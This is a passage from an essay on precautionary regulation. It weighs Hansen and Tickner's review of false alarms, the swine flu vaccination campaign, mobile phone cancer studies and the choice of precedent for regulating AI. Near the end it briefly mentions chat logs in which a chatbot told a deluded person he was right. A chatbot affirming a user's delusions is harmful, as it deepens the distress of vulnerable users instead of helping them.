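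| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 27 |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 33 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease, and the swine flu outbreak of 1976. The review concludes that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

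Critics of precaution, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that needless rules deprive people of useful products. One of their examples is nuclear power. John Graham, an American expert on risk, said that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the United States stopped building new reactors as a precaution and became more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders for reactors had fallen sharply before the accident, mainly because of cost.

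That is a good reply on nuclear power, but the figure of four false alarms in 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary, because the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, not a sample of all such rules. Another 33 were undecided, and some of those could turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

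The review's definition of a false alarm also leaves out alarms that governments rejected, even if they caused harm. In 1998 a small study suggested a connection between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no connection. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the review doesn't count the case as a false alarm, but many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. A false alarm about chatbots could likewise put off someone who would have benefited from using them, even if no government restricted them.

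The swine flu vaccination campaign shows that precautions can injure people directly. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate every American. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine. Between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of them, or 200 to 400 people, developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The rate among other people was less than one in a million.

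The mistake over food irradiation did less damage, because manufacturers had other ways to keep food safe. Similarly, an unnecessary ban on white lead indoors would have meant little more than applying an extra coat of another paint. In a related argument for precaution, Gee says that a government needs less evidence to act than a scientist needs to establish a cause. That is sensible when a good substitute exists, but the government should require stronger evidence if people would lose something they can't replace.

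### Mobile phones

Mobile phones were among Hansen and Tickner's 33 undecided cases. Two reviews for the World Health Organization, both led by a scientist at the Australian radiation safety agency ARPANSA, have since found no association between phone use and the cancers they examined. The first review covered cancers of the head (ARPANSA, 2024), and the second covered leukaemia, lymphoma and cancers of the thyroid and mouth (ARPANSA, *New study adds to evidence that mobile phones are not associated with*, 2025).

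The earlier studies were partly misleading because they relied on memory. Patients with brain cancer reported using their phones more than they really had, according to the University of Wollongong's *Mobile phones are not linked to brain cancer*. However, the international cancer research agency still classed the radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when it can't rule out a risk, according to The ASCO Post's *Mobile Phones May Not Be Linked to Brain Cancer, WHO-Backed Study Finds*.

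A product's resemblance to white lead is a reason to investigate it, but not evidence that it is harmful. In 2000, a writer could have compared mobile phones with white lead as easily as one can compare AI with it today. Phones were spreading quickly, any cancer might take decades to appear, and a powerful industry had reason to play down any danger, but the cancers did not appear.

The choice of precedent also tends to favour a particular policy. The forever-chemicals essay notes that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want strict control by experts, while those who compare it with electricity want governments not to hold it back. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, none of which would suggest to most people that AI causes harm slowly. Comparing AI with white lead makes early restriction look wise from the start.

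The cases of the Dutch parents and the Robodebt claimants don't need a precedent, because investigators have documented what happened to them. The evidence on chatbots and mental illness is more like the early evidence on phones, since psychosis has many causes and families naturally look for an explanation. But scientists never established how a phone's radio waves could cause cancer, whereas a chat log can show that a chatbot told a deluded person he was right.
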